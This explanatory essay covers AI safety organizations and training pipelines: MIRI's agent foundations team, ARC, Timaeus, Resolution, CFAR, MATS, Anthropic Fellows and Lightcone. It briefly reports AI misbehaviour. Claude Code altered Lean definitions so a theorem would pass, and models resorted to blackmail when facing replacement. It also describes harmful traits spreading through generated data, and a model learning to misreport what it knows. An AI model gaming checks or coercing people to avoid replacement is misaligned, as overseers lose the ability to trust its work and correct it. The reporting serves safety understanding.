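Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the agent foundations team and sponsored it within MIRI. In June 2024 MIRI announced that the team would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers. It said that rapid progress in AI had made Soares and Yudkowsky increasingly pessimistic that the work would produce results in time, and that they had turned to other priorities, mainly the campaign for a halt.

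MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a new focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship. MIRI would then have received donations earmarked for the team and handled its administration, as it already did for the research group AI Impacts. In the end the leaders preferred to separate from the team completely. They did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though MIRI continued to sponsor some other alignment research.

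Closing the team fit poorly with MIRI's campaign for a worldwide halt. A halt would be valuable largely because it would give people more time, and agent foundations is slow work that would benefit from it. Even if Soares and Yudkowsky were right to leave alignment to smarter minds than ours, those minds could presumably use earlier work as a starting point. But the split also helped the researchers, who could set their own agenda outside MIRI and approach donors who disliked its politics.

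About five weeks after leaving MIRI, Abram Demski (2024) reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he still had no funding. MIRI's deliberations, followed by grant applications and job hunting, had taken up much of his research time that year. People inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue roughly the same research, so he opened an account on Patreon, a site where supporters make monthly payments. One reader calculated that he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest level then available to earn a salary. Others urged him to add more expensive levels, and one person quickly signed up to pay $500.

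The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), a small organization, applied for money on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. It received only modest amounts from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and its organizers expected the researchers to keep applying for funding separately. The team's members had lost both their salaries and their shared employer, and for some time no other organization took that employer's place.

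Demski kept working on what he calls tiling agents, trying to determine when an agent that can modify itself or build a successor will preserve the properties that make it safe. The difficulty is that an agent can't predict in detail what a smarter successor will do, so it has to decide whether to trust the successor based on general facts, such as its goals. People face the same problem when deciding whether to trust an AI system.

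He also wanted to work in the open. Years of secrecy at MIRI had left him "somewhat burned-out". The idea had been that "something would happen" if the researchers found something good enough, but he had never been clear what. He believed that secrecy had slowed the research by cutting it off from other people's reactions, and he began holding some of his research calls as public discussions. Demski lost his income when he left MIRI, but leaving also freed him from the secrecy, which for him had been one of the main obstacles to independent theory.

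### ARC and Timaeus

Other independent theory teams kept working after MIRI's closed. One was the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded in Berkeley in 2021 after leaving OpenAI. A group inside ARC that tested AI models later became a separate nonprofit, METR, and ARC continued its theoretical research.

ARC's first big problem was how to get an AI system to report the information it has. For example, a system might guard a diamond and predict what the security camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the lens. The system's internal calculations might register the theft, but if people trained it by checking its answers against the video, it could learn to give the answer they would reach from watching the video, which is that the diamond is still there. ARC wanted a training method that would get the system to report the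 theft.

That led ARC to heuristic arguments, which are less strict than proofs. Nobody can prove much about a neural network with billions of parameters, but a heuristic argument gives a best estimate. It treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection, then corrects for it. One use is estimating the chance of very rare failures. If a model does something disastrous on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of catching it. An estimate based on the model's inner structure might reveal the risk even if no test triggers the failure.

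Christiano, ARC's founder, left for the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024, and Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI researcher, became head of ARC. ARC had always been small, and in 2025 it listed five full-time researchers.

Timaeus, a nonprofit founded in 2023, took its ideas from a different part of mathematics. One can picture a model's error as a landscape, where each location is one possible setting of the model's adjustable numbers and the height is the error at that setting. Many different settings of a neural network produce exactly the same behavior, so the lowest point usually isn't at the bottom of a smooth bowl, the shape that classical statistics assumes.

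A simple example shows why. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*, and the right answer is always zero. Any setting with *a* = 0 or *b* = 0 is perfect, so the perfect settings form a cross. The point where its arms meet is a singularity, a place where the shape is not smooth. Far more settings are nearly perfect around a cross than around the bottom of a bowl, which affects where training is likely to end up.

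Singular learning theory studies how this geometry affects what a model learns and how well it generalizes to inputs unlike those it trained on. This matters for safety because a model can do well in training and still act dangerously elsewhere. AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists a change in the inputs, a badly specified reward and a failure of human oversight among the possible causes. Timaeus hoped to find out when during training people could best influence a model's later behavior. Unlike logical induction, singular learning theory applied to neural networks that people were actually training, and Timaeus tested it on models with billions of adjustable numbers.

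### How Resolution began

In June 2026 researchers from Timaeus and from the AI Security Institute's alignment team announced a joint nonprofit called Sequent, which they soon renamed Resolution. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, was the institute's chief scientist and had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, where he helped develop the method of training models on human preferences. Daniel Murfet, the research head of Timaeus, had left a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment. Resolution planned a large office in Berkeley, with other researchers working remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere, and hoped to have 40 to 80 full-time-equivalent staff within two years.

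Resolution's founders think lab safety work is mostly reactive. The labs' methods often work, but nobody can say in advance when they will stop working. The founders want reasons to be confident in a superintelligence's safety before anyone trains one. They do not expect a complete proof of safety, and they say each of their approaches could fail.

Irving's specialty, debate, shows how the approaches are supposed to fit together. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge, and training rewards the winner. Lying is meant to lose because the opponent can expose it. A theorist might prove that honest play is the stable outcome of this game, but the proof is useless if training never reaches that outcome, and debate has no theory of which outcome training will reach. Singular learning theory might supply one. The founders also hope to prove that, under certain assumptions,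 a method like debate becomes safe enough given sufficient data and training time. Those assumptions may not hold for neural networks, and the founders don't plan to prove the result for them, but they want to bring real training as close to the assumptions as they can.

Much of the argument for a single large organization is speed. If separate groups exchange ideas only every six months and superintelligence arrives in a few years, they won't have many exchanges before then. Resolution gives each research director considerable freedom over topics and hiring, in the hope of keeping the advantages of small teams.

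The founders had hoped to raise $100–150 million initially. Coefficient Giving granted Resolution $160 million, of which $108 million is a base grant and $52 million depends on Resolution's success in hiring and its need for computing power. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. The base grant would have covered 14 years of spending at MIRI's 2020 level.

Some of the money will pay for things MIRI's agent foundations team hardly needed, such as computing power and large quantities of AI-generated text. But Resolution also pays well above what nonprofits and universities usually do, though it can't match the equity that labs offer, and this could make it harder for smaller theory groups to compete for researchers. Its founders acknowledge that experienced researchers are scarce and that they may be competing for people other new organizations need. They also plan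 to hire few researchers who still need much mentoring, so Resolution may do little to increase the supply of experienced ones.

### The case for staying outside

The founders could have joined a lab, which would have given them access to the best models, ready-made security and a view of how the company trains its systems. They gave two reasons for not joining one.

The first was "We might need to yell". Part of Resolution's research is a search for obstacles to alignment, and if its staff find only obstacles, they will want to say so publicly and loudly. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the new organization in *Import AI 461* partly because it could raise the alarm about dangerous behavior by the labs, so this view is not limited to the labs' critics.

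The second reason was a pull toward uniformity at the labs, where the founders believe safety research has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. A lab might promise a theorist freedom to work on something else, but more urgent problems would keep coming up. This argument explains where theory gets done better than the first does, because it doesn't require a lab to behave badly. A lab could let its theorists publish anything they liked and still end up with very little theory. The founders admit that the same could happen at Resolution.

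Jacob Tsimerman, a Canadian mathematician who had just won the Fields Medal, announced in July 2026 that he was joining OpenAI. *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* (Nichols, 2026) reported that he thought AI safety was the most important issue of our time and a machine learning lab the best place to work on it. He evidently saw a use for another institution too, because about six weeks later he announced that he was co-founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and would be its scientific director, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*.

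People have also left the labs to work on theory independently. Adam Tauman Kalai left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to start the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence with the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan. They want to define safety as precisely as cryptographers define a secure code, then invent systems that meet the definition. Christiano, Hilton, Irving and Kalai all worked at OpenAI before leading theory groups outside it, so the labs have supplied leaders for independent theory groups as well as competing with them for staff. But Kalai's institute is in Cambridge, Massachusetts, so new theory groups no longer have to be in Berkeley.

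### A theorem for $135,000

Resolution's first major output was a computer-checkable version of Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 proof that singularities of a very general kind can be "resolved". Resolving a shape that crosses or pinches itself means replacing it with a smoother one that maps onto it. Singular learning theory depends on this theorem, which lets mathematicians rewrite a complicated error landscape in simpler coordinates and read off how quickly the number of nearly perfect settings grows as the allowed error increases.

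Resolution had AI agents translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, a researcher first worked with agents to write a human-readable plan and a detailed 112-page version that broke the proof into small steps. A lead agent then assigned other agents to work out the mathematics, write the code and check progress. They produced about 600,000 lines of Lean, at an estimated AI usage cost of $135,000.

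EconoTimes' *AI Agents Expand Research Roles as Mirendil Says a Researcher Directed Training* (2026) gives the dates as 4 to 10 September, followed by a day of auditing and then a substantial reorganization of the code. The researcher stepped in about 30 times. Resolution reported no test showing that a model had become safer.

This was a result about tools, and Resolution has already used the library to extend parts of singular learning theory, impressively fast for such difficult mathematics. But Hironaka's theorem was an unusually good candidate for automation, because mathematicians had agreed for decades on what it says and the agents could follow existing literature. Problems in agent foundations often lack an agreed statement and a literature to follow. In Cartesian frames, for instance, the hard part was finding the right definition of "observe". Once Garrabrant had it, the proof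 about observing and controlling took a few lines.

Lean can check that a proof follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions capture what the researcher meant. *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a Manifund funding proposal that covers agent foundations, reports that Claude Code had changed definitions to make a theorem easier to prove. It proposes that people write the statements and machines write the proofs. This works well when the statements are short and the proofs are long, which is often not the case in a young theory.

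### The new team

The new agent foundations team consists of Gillen, Demski, Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni. Gillen described it as continuing in the spirit of MIRI's team, and listed logical induction and Cartesian frames among the work it wants to build on. The announcement did not include a location for the team. Resolution's main office is in Berkeley, but it lets researchers work elsewhere, so the team may have re-formed without all its members moving to the same city.

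Its first projects concern how minds form concepts, what makes trust and authority legitimate, and better foundations for game theory. Demski was already working on the second question when he opened his Patreon account. The team plans to recruit more experienced researchers soon, and interns and junior researchers later.

The team's members joined partly to see whether AI could speed up their research, but Gillen was unsure how much it would help. The bigger worry was that a group trying to automate alignment research might discover ways to make AI more capable in general and shorten the time left. Gillen's best guess was that Resolution would stick to using existing models well. Even so, the announcement said that joining was not an endorsement of everything else Resolution does. Resolution plans to publish some of its internal discussions on the subject.

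Gillen also thinks that most AI safety research, including the team's own, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and that delaying or stopping the race toward it generally matters more. MIRI dropped the team because of a similar view, but Gillen still saw value in "continuing to chip away" in case there is more time than expected. Now that separate organizations pay for MIRI's work and the new team's, the two no longer have to agree on whether the research is worth continuing.

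### Two years without a home

Demski lost much of his research time in 2024 to MIRI's decision and the search for money, and anyone else who had to apply for individual grants will have lost some too. The interruption also disrupted the training of successors. After June 2024, newcomers who wanted to learn agent foundations could no longer join MIRI's team, and the new team is not yet taking juniors.

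How much the two-year gap matters depends on when superintelligence arrives. If it is three years away, the research would probably have come too late anyway, but if it is thirty years away, the gap is a modest setback. The gap does the most damage if superintelligence arrives somewhere in between, when the theory might otherwise have been ready just in time.

The team re-formed with a grant from a San Francisco funder at Resolution, an organization whose founders had mostly come from a British government institute and Timaeus. This did not require persuading MIRI or a lab to change its mind. Until the grant arrived, independent theory had survived in small groups, any of which could have closed if a few people had lost interest.

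The grant removes some of that fragility but creates a new risk, because Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now. Two people's loss of confidence was enough to end MIRI's agent foundations team in 2024, and a change of view at one foundation could now threaten several theory teams at once. The base grant is large enough to give Resolution time to find other donors, which it says it intends to do, but it first wants to show that partly automated research works. The agent foundations team's future may therefore depend on whether that approach succeeds, and the team's own members have doubts about it.

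The most likely other donors have ties to the labs. Resolution expects new money from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's stock market listing. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, has projected that wealth from AI could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Stan (2026) concluded in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny was becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations".

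A donor's AI shares can create this risk even if the donor never interferes. If a theory group published strong evidence that alignment was failing, and investors believed it, the shares funding its next grant could lose value. Donors who sell their shares early and give the money away without conditions would largely avoid the problem. Resolution's staff remain freer to speak than lab employees, since no AI company can fire them.

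Resolution's dependence on the labs' models is harder to avoid. Its researchers plan to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, so part of a grant meant to put them on a more even footing with the labs will probably go to those companies. Resolution expects companies will keep some of their strongest models private for long periods and may share them only with outsiders whose security is good enough. In some cases a lab may not be allowed to decide on its own who gets access.

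MIRI's old team could work without any of this. Its researchers needed salaries, whiteboards and each other, so no company could have stopped them by withdrawing a product. If automated research works, theorists without the newest models will fall behind those who have them, and Resolution might have to ask a lab for access to a model while warning the public about the same lab.

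## CFAR workshops and the fellowships that now bring people into the field

In the 2010s, CFAR's workshops helped MIRI find researchers with the unusual talents it needed. Participants paid to spend a few days learning to think more clearly, and some left intending to work on AI risk. The workshops stopped in 2020. Newcomers today are more likely to enter AI safety through a research fellowship, which pays them to work for several months under an experienced mentor. Many mentors work at frontier labs.

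### Four and a half days in a shared house

The usual CFAR workshop began on a Wednesday evening and lasted four and a half days. Guests and instructors stayed in one large house, where classes and conversation filled most of their waking hours. From 2012 to 2020, CFAR charged $3,900 for the workshop.

On the first evening, participants listed problems in their own lives that they wanted to fix, and they practiced on these for the rest of the workshop. CFAR's current *Sample Schedule* keeps many of the old classes and has lessons on changing habits and on when to trust a gut prediction. One evening, participants can test their fears by singing in public or asking a stranger for something.

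CFAR took some of its techniques from academic psychology and adapted others, but it invented double crux, a method for two people who disagree. A crux is a reason so important to a belief that a person would give up the belief on learning the reason was false. A double crux is a single claim that would change one person's mind if it were false and the other's if it were true.

Suppose Maya thinks a friend should join the safety team at a frontier lab, and Tom thinks the friend should stay away. Maya first mentions the salary. When Tom asks whether she would give the same advice if the job paid less, she says yes, so the salary isn't a crux. After more questions, she realizes that her advice depends on the safety team having the power to delay a dangerous model. Without that power, she would tell the friend to work somewhere else. Tom doubts that any company would hold back a profitable model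 because its safety team objected, but he would change his advice if he learned that companies did. They can now stop arguing about their friend and look for cases where a lab delayed a model. If they disagree about what those cases show, they can look for a crux again.

The method works only if both people are willing to say what would change their minds, and most people find that uncomfortable in front of strangers. CFAR therefore worked hard to help guests get to know each other. It kept classes small, had people work in pairs and gave them flashcards of everyone's names and faces. Many guests told Anna Salamon, CFAR's president, that a workshop was the first place they had managed to make friends since college.

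### From the workshop to MIRI

CFAR ran about sixty retreats of four days or longer between 2012 and 2020. In a December 2025 account, Salamon put total attendance at about 1,900 for CFAR programs lasting four and a half days or more. She counted people once for each program they attended, so the number of different people was lower.

Some workshop participants had no connection with AI. In *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA*, CFAR staff mentioned a local politician, a police officer and a Spanish teacher who had been happy with the workshops. But Salamon later admitted she had paid most attention to participants with mathematical or programming talent who thought in "MIRI-ish ways", and to those who might give money or organize other alumni.

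CFAR and MIRI also ran programs specifically for technical people. Timelines Wiki describes their first summer fellowship, in 2015, as relatively successful at recruiting MIRI staff. According to CFAR's *August Newsletter* (2019), the fifth fellowship brought 31 mathematicians, programmers and researchers to CFAR's venue in Bodega Bay, on the coast north of San Francisco, for two weeks. They attempted alignment research, practiced double crux and heard Paul Christiano talk about his work. Shorter workshops for computer scientists had started in February 2018. Eight alumni of these workshops had since taken full-time jobs in AI safety, and about half of them said the workshops had played a substantial part.

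This recruiting brought in much of CFAR's funding. Salamon said that a large majority of donations in those years came from people worried about AI risk, who gave because CFAR found staff for MIRI or because they expected CFAR to reduce the risk in some other way. Some guests moved to the Bay Area for a job at MIRI, and others probably moved because their new friends lived there.

MIRI's secrecy complicated the recruiting because the computer scientists at a workshop could not hear about the research they might be joining, and so could not judge it directly. Salamon (2022), in *Comment reply*, explained that she had tried to let them judge MIRI by how well its people seemed to think. That gave her a reason to look clever, so she avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks. She also often kept her opinions to herself when they sounded foolish or conflicted with MIRI's and seemed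 likely to be wrong. Though ordinary in recruiting, these were bad habits for a workshop on honest reasoning.

### Why the workshops stopped

In early March 2020, CFAR canceled its in-person workshops for the rest of the year because of the coronavirus. One was due to start within a week and would have been a kind of final exam for CFAR's trainee instructors, who had numbered 20 the previous summer. According to its *December Newsletter*, CFAR ended the training program and gave its staff a "workshop sabbatical" until about September. Afterward it experimented with coaching and online teaching.

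The pandemic explains the cancellations but not the length of the gap. Apart from four workshops in the Czech Republic in the fall of 2022, CFAR held no more of its standard workshops until November 2025, years after most of the world had resumed holding conferences. Salamon had lost confidence in what she was doing, and she has explained why in unusual detail for the head of an organization that still needed donors.

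Salamon's main criticism in 2022 was that CFAR had rarely tested its techniques on difficult real-world problems. The staff kept a class if they believed in it and the guests liked it and seemed changed by it. Salamon had hoped that caring about AI risk would keep everyone honest, since only techniques that worked would help. But nobody could tell within a few months whether a technique had made AI safer, while the staff could tell right away whether it had persuaded someone to consider a career in AI safety, so CFAR drifted toward techniques that persuaded people.

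Her example was "internal double crux", a 90-minute exercise in which people argued with themselves about whether the danger from AI was real. It was meant to reconcile their abstract reasoning with their gut expectations. She had based it on how mathematicians read a proof, questioning a theorem they already accept until they see why it must be true. But she featured it prominently in the workshops for computer scientists largely because it often convinced people to take AI risk seriously.

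Salamon describes a man she calls Bob, who had burned out working on AI safety. After the exercise, he said he was no longer very worried about burnout, went back to the work, and burned out again about a year later. Salamon had several similar stories, and came to believe that people often used the technique to talk themselves into something they already wanted to believe.

In 2025 she added that CFAR had too often tried to do something "to" its guests without listening to them with equal care, and that it had claimed more authority than it deserved. Many staff had worked more than 60 hours a week, and she compared the damage to them and their relationships with what happens to traveling bands.

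Duncan Sabien, CFAR's former curriculum director, was harsher in a comment on the announcement of the new workshops. He wrote that some staff had agendas they did not always disclose and that a guest's interests could come second, third or lower. He thought more than 95% of guests had not been affected, but he would strongly discourage his friends and family from going. He did not describe particular incidents. Salamon and Sabien disagree about whether CFAR should have resumed its workshops, but they agree that it sometimes treated guests as a means to something else.

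### The return of CFAR

After a small trial in June 2025, CFAR held a pilot workshop in California in November and another near Austin, Texas, in January 2026. In *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*, posted on 16 June, Kingsley and pregreene announced a workshop for 30 September to 4 October in the San Francisco Bay Area. CFAR had earlier expected to run about four workshops in 2026.

About two-thirds of the material is old. The new third is meant to make guests more willing to trust their own judgment. They spend much of the last day in pairs, taking turns of about ten minutes as the "hero", who works on anything they like, and the "sidekick", who helps as directed. Guests at the November pilot rated this exercise above every other activity. Salamon was relieved by how relaxed it felt, since similar exercises had left earlier guests feeling hurried or attacked.

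CFAR is now a much smaller operation. Full-time employees did most of the teaching before 2020, but all the instructors and curriculum developers are now very part-time. CFAR's staff page lists seven people, including Salamon, and 16 former staff, though it omits Sabien. CFAR's *Mission* counts around eight part-time curriculum developers and describes the organization as mostly remote. CFAR no longer has an office in Berkeley or anywhere else.

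In December 2025 CFAR had about $129,000, enough for four months, and its November workshop had lost $28,400. The full price of a workshop is now $5,000, with lower rates for people who are young or earn less. Salamon no longer wants people to donate or attend on the grounds that it might help with AI risk, and said she would close CFAR rather than go back to that approach.

CFAR has resumed its workshops but no longer aims to recruit people for AI safety, which was what made the workshops important to MIRI. By the time CFAR reopened, other organizations were recruiting for the field on a larger scale.

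### MATS

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a nonprofit research fellowship with offices in Berkeley and London. It had trained 446 fellows in its first four years and more than 500 by June 2026, according to its notice on DMANET (2026), a mailing list for mathematicians and computer scientists. Its largest program so far had 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. Most fellows still do the program in Berkeley, even if they later take jobs in San Francisco.

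About 2,200 people applied for those 120 places, or about 18 for each place. MATS used language models to reject applicants who clearly fell short and to score the rest. For experimental research, half the score depended on research skill, 35% on technical ability and 15% on soft skills. About 600 people then applied to particular mentors, who ranked them.

MATS fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks on a research project and meet their mentor at least once a week. For the summer program, MATS offered each fellow $15,000 and another $12,000 for computing, plus housing, meals and travel. About three-quarters of fellows stay on for a funded extension of six to twelve months. MATS added a fall program in 2026 and now runs three programs a year.

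The mentors come from frontier labs (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. The labs' influence is most obvious in what MATS calls the "megastream", a large group of mentors who share applicants. It begins with a session run by Anthropic where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood and elsewhere pitch projects. Fellows have about a week to try some out before stating their preferences. MATS tells applicants that people in the megastream often end up working at Anthropic, Redwood or OpenAI.

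Other groups are much closer to the old Berkeley research. In summer 2026 Abram Demski offered to supervise agent foundations projects on when people can justifiably trust an AI system. He wanted both philosophical and mathematical skill, but would consider a good philosopher with almost no mathematics. ARC also took fellows in its Berkeley office. MATS therefore gave newcomers a way to learn independent theory while Resolution's agent foundations team was not yet taking juniors.

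### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic started its own fellowship as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, with the first group due to begin in March 2025. By the fall of 2026, Anthropic had taken more than 200 fellows, and over 65% had published work from their fellowship. Fellows work with Anthropic mentors for four months and have about $15,000 a month for computing. Applicants don't need a doctorate or machine learning experience.

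Anthropic's mentors pitch the projects, which must fit the company's research priorities. In one project, fellows studied "subliminal learning". They had a model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on them. The second model acquired the same preference, though the numbers had no apparent connection with owls. Harmful traits could spread in the same way, even after careful filtering of the data, but only when both models were built on the same underlying model. This matters to companies that train new models on the output of older ones. People could reach this result only by experimenting on models, however well they reasoned.

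The program now extends beyond safety research. USC Viterbi's *Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists tracks for AI safety, AI security, machine learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. Judging by their names, the systems and reinforcement learning tracks could be as useful for building stronger models as for making them safe.

### Where the fellows go

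The programs' figures on their alumni are hard to compare, because each reports something different.

| Group | What its alumni did next |
|---|---|
| MATS, finished before 2025 | 80% work in AI safety or security; 10% co-founded an active startup in the field |
| MATS extension, spring 2024 | 33% independent research; 22% doctoral study; 6% technical safety organizations; 17% no job yet |
| Anthropic Fellows, past cohorts | Over 35% joined Anthropic full time to work on safety |

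The 80% figure includes safety jobs at labs. MATS has counted more than 200 alumni at employers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood and the AI Security Institute, but that total does not separate those who joined companies from those who joined nonprofits.

The MATS review of the 2024 extension is more specific, but its percentages suggest it covers only about 18 people. Most had hoped to join a frontier lab, and the program had mentors from labs. By that December, about five months after they finished, MATS had found no clear case of anyone succeeding. Anthropic's own program is a far more direct route to a lab job. If its 35% rate held for all 200 fellows, about 70 would have joined the company as safety researchers in under two years.

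Some MATS alumni have started organizations instead. In an earlier MATS alumni survey, one respondent said that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, would not exist without the program. Another thought Timaeus was founded more than a year sooner because of MATS. Researchers from Timaeus later helped found Resolution, the largest new organization for theoretical research outside the labs.

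### Research skills instead of general reasoning

The fellowships fix what Salamon considered CFAR's worst fault, the lack of a good way to check whether its work succeeded. Fellows can test their code, and other researchers can look for mistakes in their finished papers. Guests who felt wiser after a workshop had no comparable test. Fellows also get paid, while CFAR's guests had to pay $3,900 or ask for financial help. A bad research project wastes a few months, but a bad technique for changing one's own mind can damage the judgment needed to notice the problem.

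Eight CFAR alumni were in new jobs after 18 months. MATS's record looks far better, but much of the difference probably comes from whom each program admitted. Nearly all of MATS's applicants must already have wanted to work in the field, and it accepted one in 18. CFAR's workshops for computer scientists also accepted people with no previous interest in AI safety. Neither record shows how many participants would have found such jobs anyway.

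The fellowships may teach newcomers to answer a mentor's questions before they have formed their own. Someone who spends four months studying how a dangerous trait spreads between models will learn a lot about models, but the project gives them no particular reason to ask whether Anthropic should be training the next one. Short programs also favor questions that a beginner can answer in a few months, so they suit experiments better than agent foundations, where the search for definitions is slow.

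Fellows also have careers to think about. When MATS surveyed alumni in 2025, 32 credited the program with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Alumni who were doing well were probably the most likely to reply. If a reference from an Anthropic researcher can start a career, a fellow has some reason to avoid criticizing Anthropic early on. In late 2025 MATS also interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about how to prepare people for jobs. It is sensible for a training program to consult employers, but few employers want to hire people who think their organization should shut down.

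There is no direct evidence that fellows withhold criticism of the labs, and some of their work is awkward for the labs. Anthropic's fellows tested 16 leading models in simulated companies and found that models from several developers resorted to harmful behavior, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict over goals. However, a lab can more easily welcome criticism of how models behave than criticism of its decision to build them.

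CFAR was not a neutral place to think about such decisions either. It recruited mainly for one institute, and its president kept quiet about some of her disagreements with that institute's views. MATS offers a broader range of views than CFAR did, since a fellow can choose among 100 mentors who disagree about a great deal, including whether theory is worth doing. The worry about neutrality applies more strongly to Anthropic's program, where one company sets the priorities and then hires a large share of the fellows.

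But CFAR did give people time to reconsider what they were doing with their lives before they committed to a research topic, whereas fellowship applicants have to choose a research area on the first form. It also mixed future alignment researchers with people like the police officer and the Spanish teacher. Salamon hopes the new workshops, by teaching guests to rely on their own judgment, may weaken what she called the rationalist community's "tendency to enable AI companies". With about 25 guests at a time and only a few workshops a year, CFAR will meet very few of the people deciding whether to work for an AI company.

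## The Lightcone Offices and Lighthaven as meeting places

CFAR's guests met for four and a half days, but from August 2021 people who already worked on AI risk could meet every day at the Lightcone Offices, a shared workspace in Berkeley that also provided meals. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, paid for the offices and chose who could use them. It closed them in March 2023, after its leaders came to suspect that the community they were helping was making AI more dangerous. Lightcone then opened Lighthaven, a conference campus in the same city. San Francisco has since gained a busy venue, but most of the scene's main conferences are still in Berkeley.

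### Twenty months in a WeWork

Lightcone started in a WeWork because it wanted to find out quickly whether people wanted shared space. It had the office running in three weeks. It then spent about a year deciding where to go next, and paid roughly one and a half times the rent it needed to so that it could leave at short notice. The small AI risk organizations FAR, AI Impacts and Encultured had their main offices there. Fellows from MATS, then called SERI MATS, came for about two and a half months at a time.

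In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Habryka and Pace (2023) put monthly costs at $70,000 for rent, $35,000 for food and drink, and about $5,000 for contractors, a total of $110,000. Over the 20 months from August 2021 through March 2023, that comes to $2.2 million. They estimated that 500 to 600 people had used the offices, including guests and people who came only for a party, so the average cost was about $4,000 per person. Staff time, which they guessed at $75,000 a year, would add $125,000 over the same period.

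The cost per person varied widely around the average, since someone who came to one party cost Lightcone far less than someone who ate lunch there every day. About 100 people had more or less permanent access. If Lightcone had spent all the money on them, that would have been $22,000 each, or $1,100 a month, for workspace and meals.

Whether that was good value depends on how much more people got done there. One reader guessed that the offices held 30 full-time workers, each of whom would have been a third less productive elsewhere. On that guess, Lightcone was getting ten extra worker-months each month for $11,000 each, which is close to the cost of hiring another researcher. A former MATS fellow was more enthusiastic, and thought they had learned more than three times as fast because they spent a summer among other alignment researchers.

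These sums all assume that more work was a good thing. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, had stopped assuming it.

### Why Habryka and Pace closed the offices

Habryka had thought of the offices as fuel for a community that was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. By October 2022 he had written a long list of reasons to doubt this. The following month the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and turned out to be a fraud. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors. Habryka thought FTX was unusual mainly in its size. In much of the community around him, he saw the same looseness about honesty and the same aggressive plans justified by the good they were supposed to do.

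Habryka's worries about AI went further back. People concerned about AI risk had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and he would have felt better about a world without the three companies. Hearing that advanced AI might be dangerous seemed to make people more excited about it and more eager to build it first. He also guessed that safety researchers' work on training models with human preferences had made AI much easier to sell, which brought in investment and perhaps set off a race between Microsoft and Google.

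Anthropic worried Habryka in particular. As he understood its plan, the company would do a lot of work on more capable models, gain influence, and then behave more carefully than its rivals when AI became really dangerous. This could work only if its leaders were trustworthy, and he said he could judge their character only marginally better than he had been able to judge that of FTX's leaders.

He had also come to dislike how the offices affected people's status. He had felt strong pressure to keep out interesting people who were slightly awkward, and had given in to it, which he later thought was probably "a terrible mistake". Several influential people had privately asked him to delete LessWrong posts or threaten their authors, some of whom had written that OpenAI didn't seem to take alignment very seriously. None of those who asked had first posted a reply arguing their side. If such requests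 were common, some criticism of the labs was meeting resistance in Berkeley as well as inside the companies.

Habryka also offered a less flattering explanation for his views. He missed what his surroundings had been like before they became more professional, and people in that position often invent sophisticated reasons for preferring the past.

His colleague Ben Pace had more ordinary complaints. Lightcone was by then running two sites, and he thought he needed to spend at least a fifth of every week at the offices to know how they were working. An office is also hard to experiment with, because once people have desks they mostly want to be left alone. Pace had hoped that members would start projects together and push each other to do great things, but with a few exceptions they hadn't.

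Pace was also unhappy about who was coming. He had chosen members partly because he admired their work, but increasingly because they were in good standing with the wider community, for example because they had major funding or their research was widely read. More of them now seemed to want an interesting, well-paid job among nice people. One newcomer said they were looking for "the next Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano", then admitted to not knowing much about Yudkowsky. OpenAI and Anthropic were absorbing the community's money and talent, while institutions whose principles Pace shared, such as MIRI and CFAR, were shrinking or going without support.

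### Objections from readers

Lightcone said that "a huge component" of what its offices did was cause people to work at OpenAI and Anthropic or support them in other ways, and that the two companies were central players in an arms race then under way. It was replying to a reader who recruits people into AI safety in France. The reader did not see what the founding of OpenAI, more than seven years earlier, had to do with an office in 2023, and thought Lightcone could have let in only people it trusted. Nobody gave a number, but the people who ran the offices had strong reason to wish this weren't true, so their admission is fairly good evidence that a Berkeley meeting place helped staff the San Francisco labs.

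Pace added that he had tried to run the offices as a good custodian of the whole effective altruism community would, and so had admitted people he didn't much respect. He compared Lightcone to a well-run department in a company that sells something harmful. The department may treat people well, but its work still keeps the company going.

Other readers doubted that the closure would achieve much. One said that the organizations in the building had raised money for a new office from the same pool of donors within a few weeks. If so, closing the offices hardly reduced the amount of AI safety work in Berkeley. Several groups share space there today, for instance at 2150 Shattuck Avenue. The closure did change how Lightcone's staff spent their time and whom they felt responsible for.

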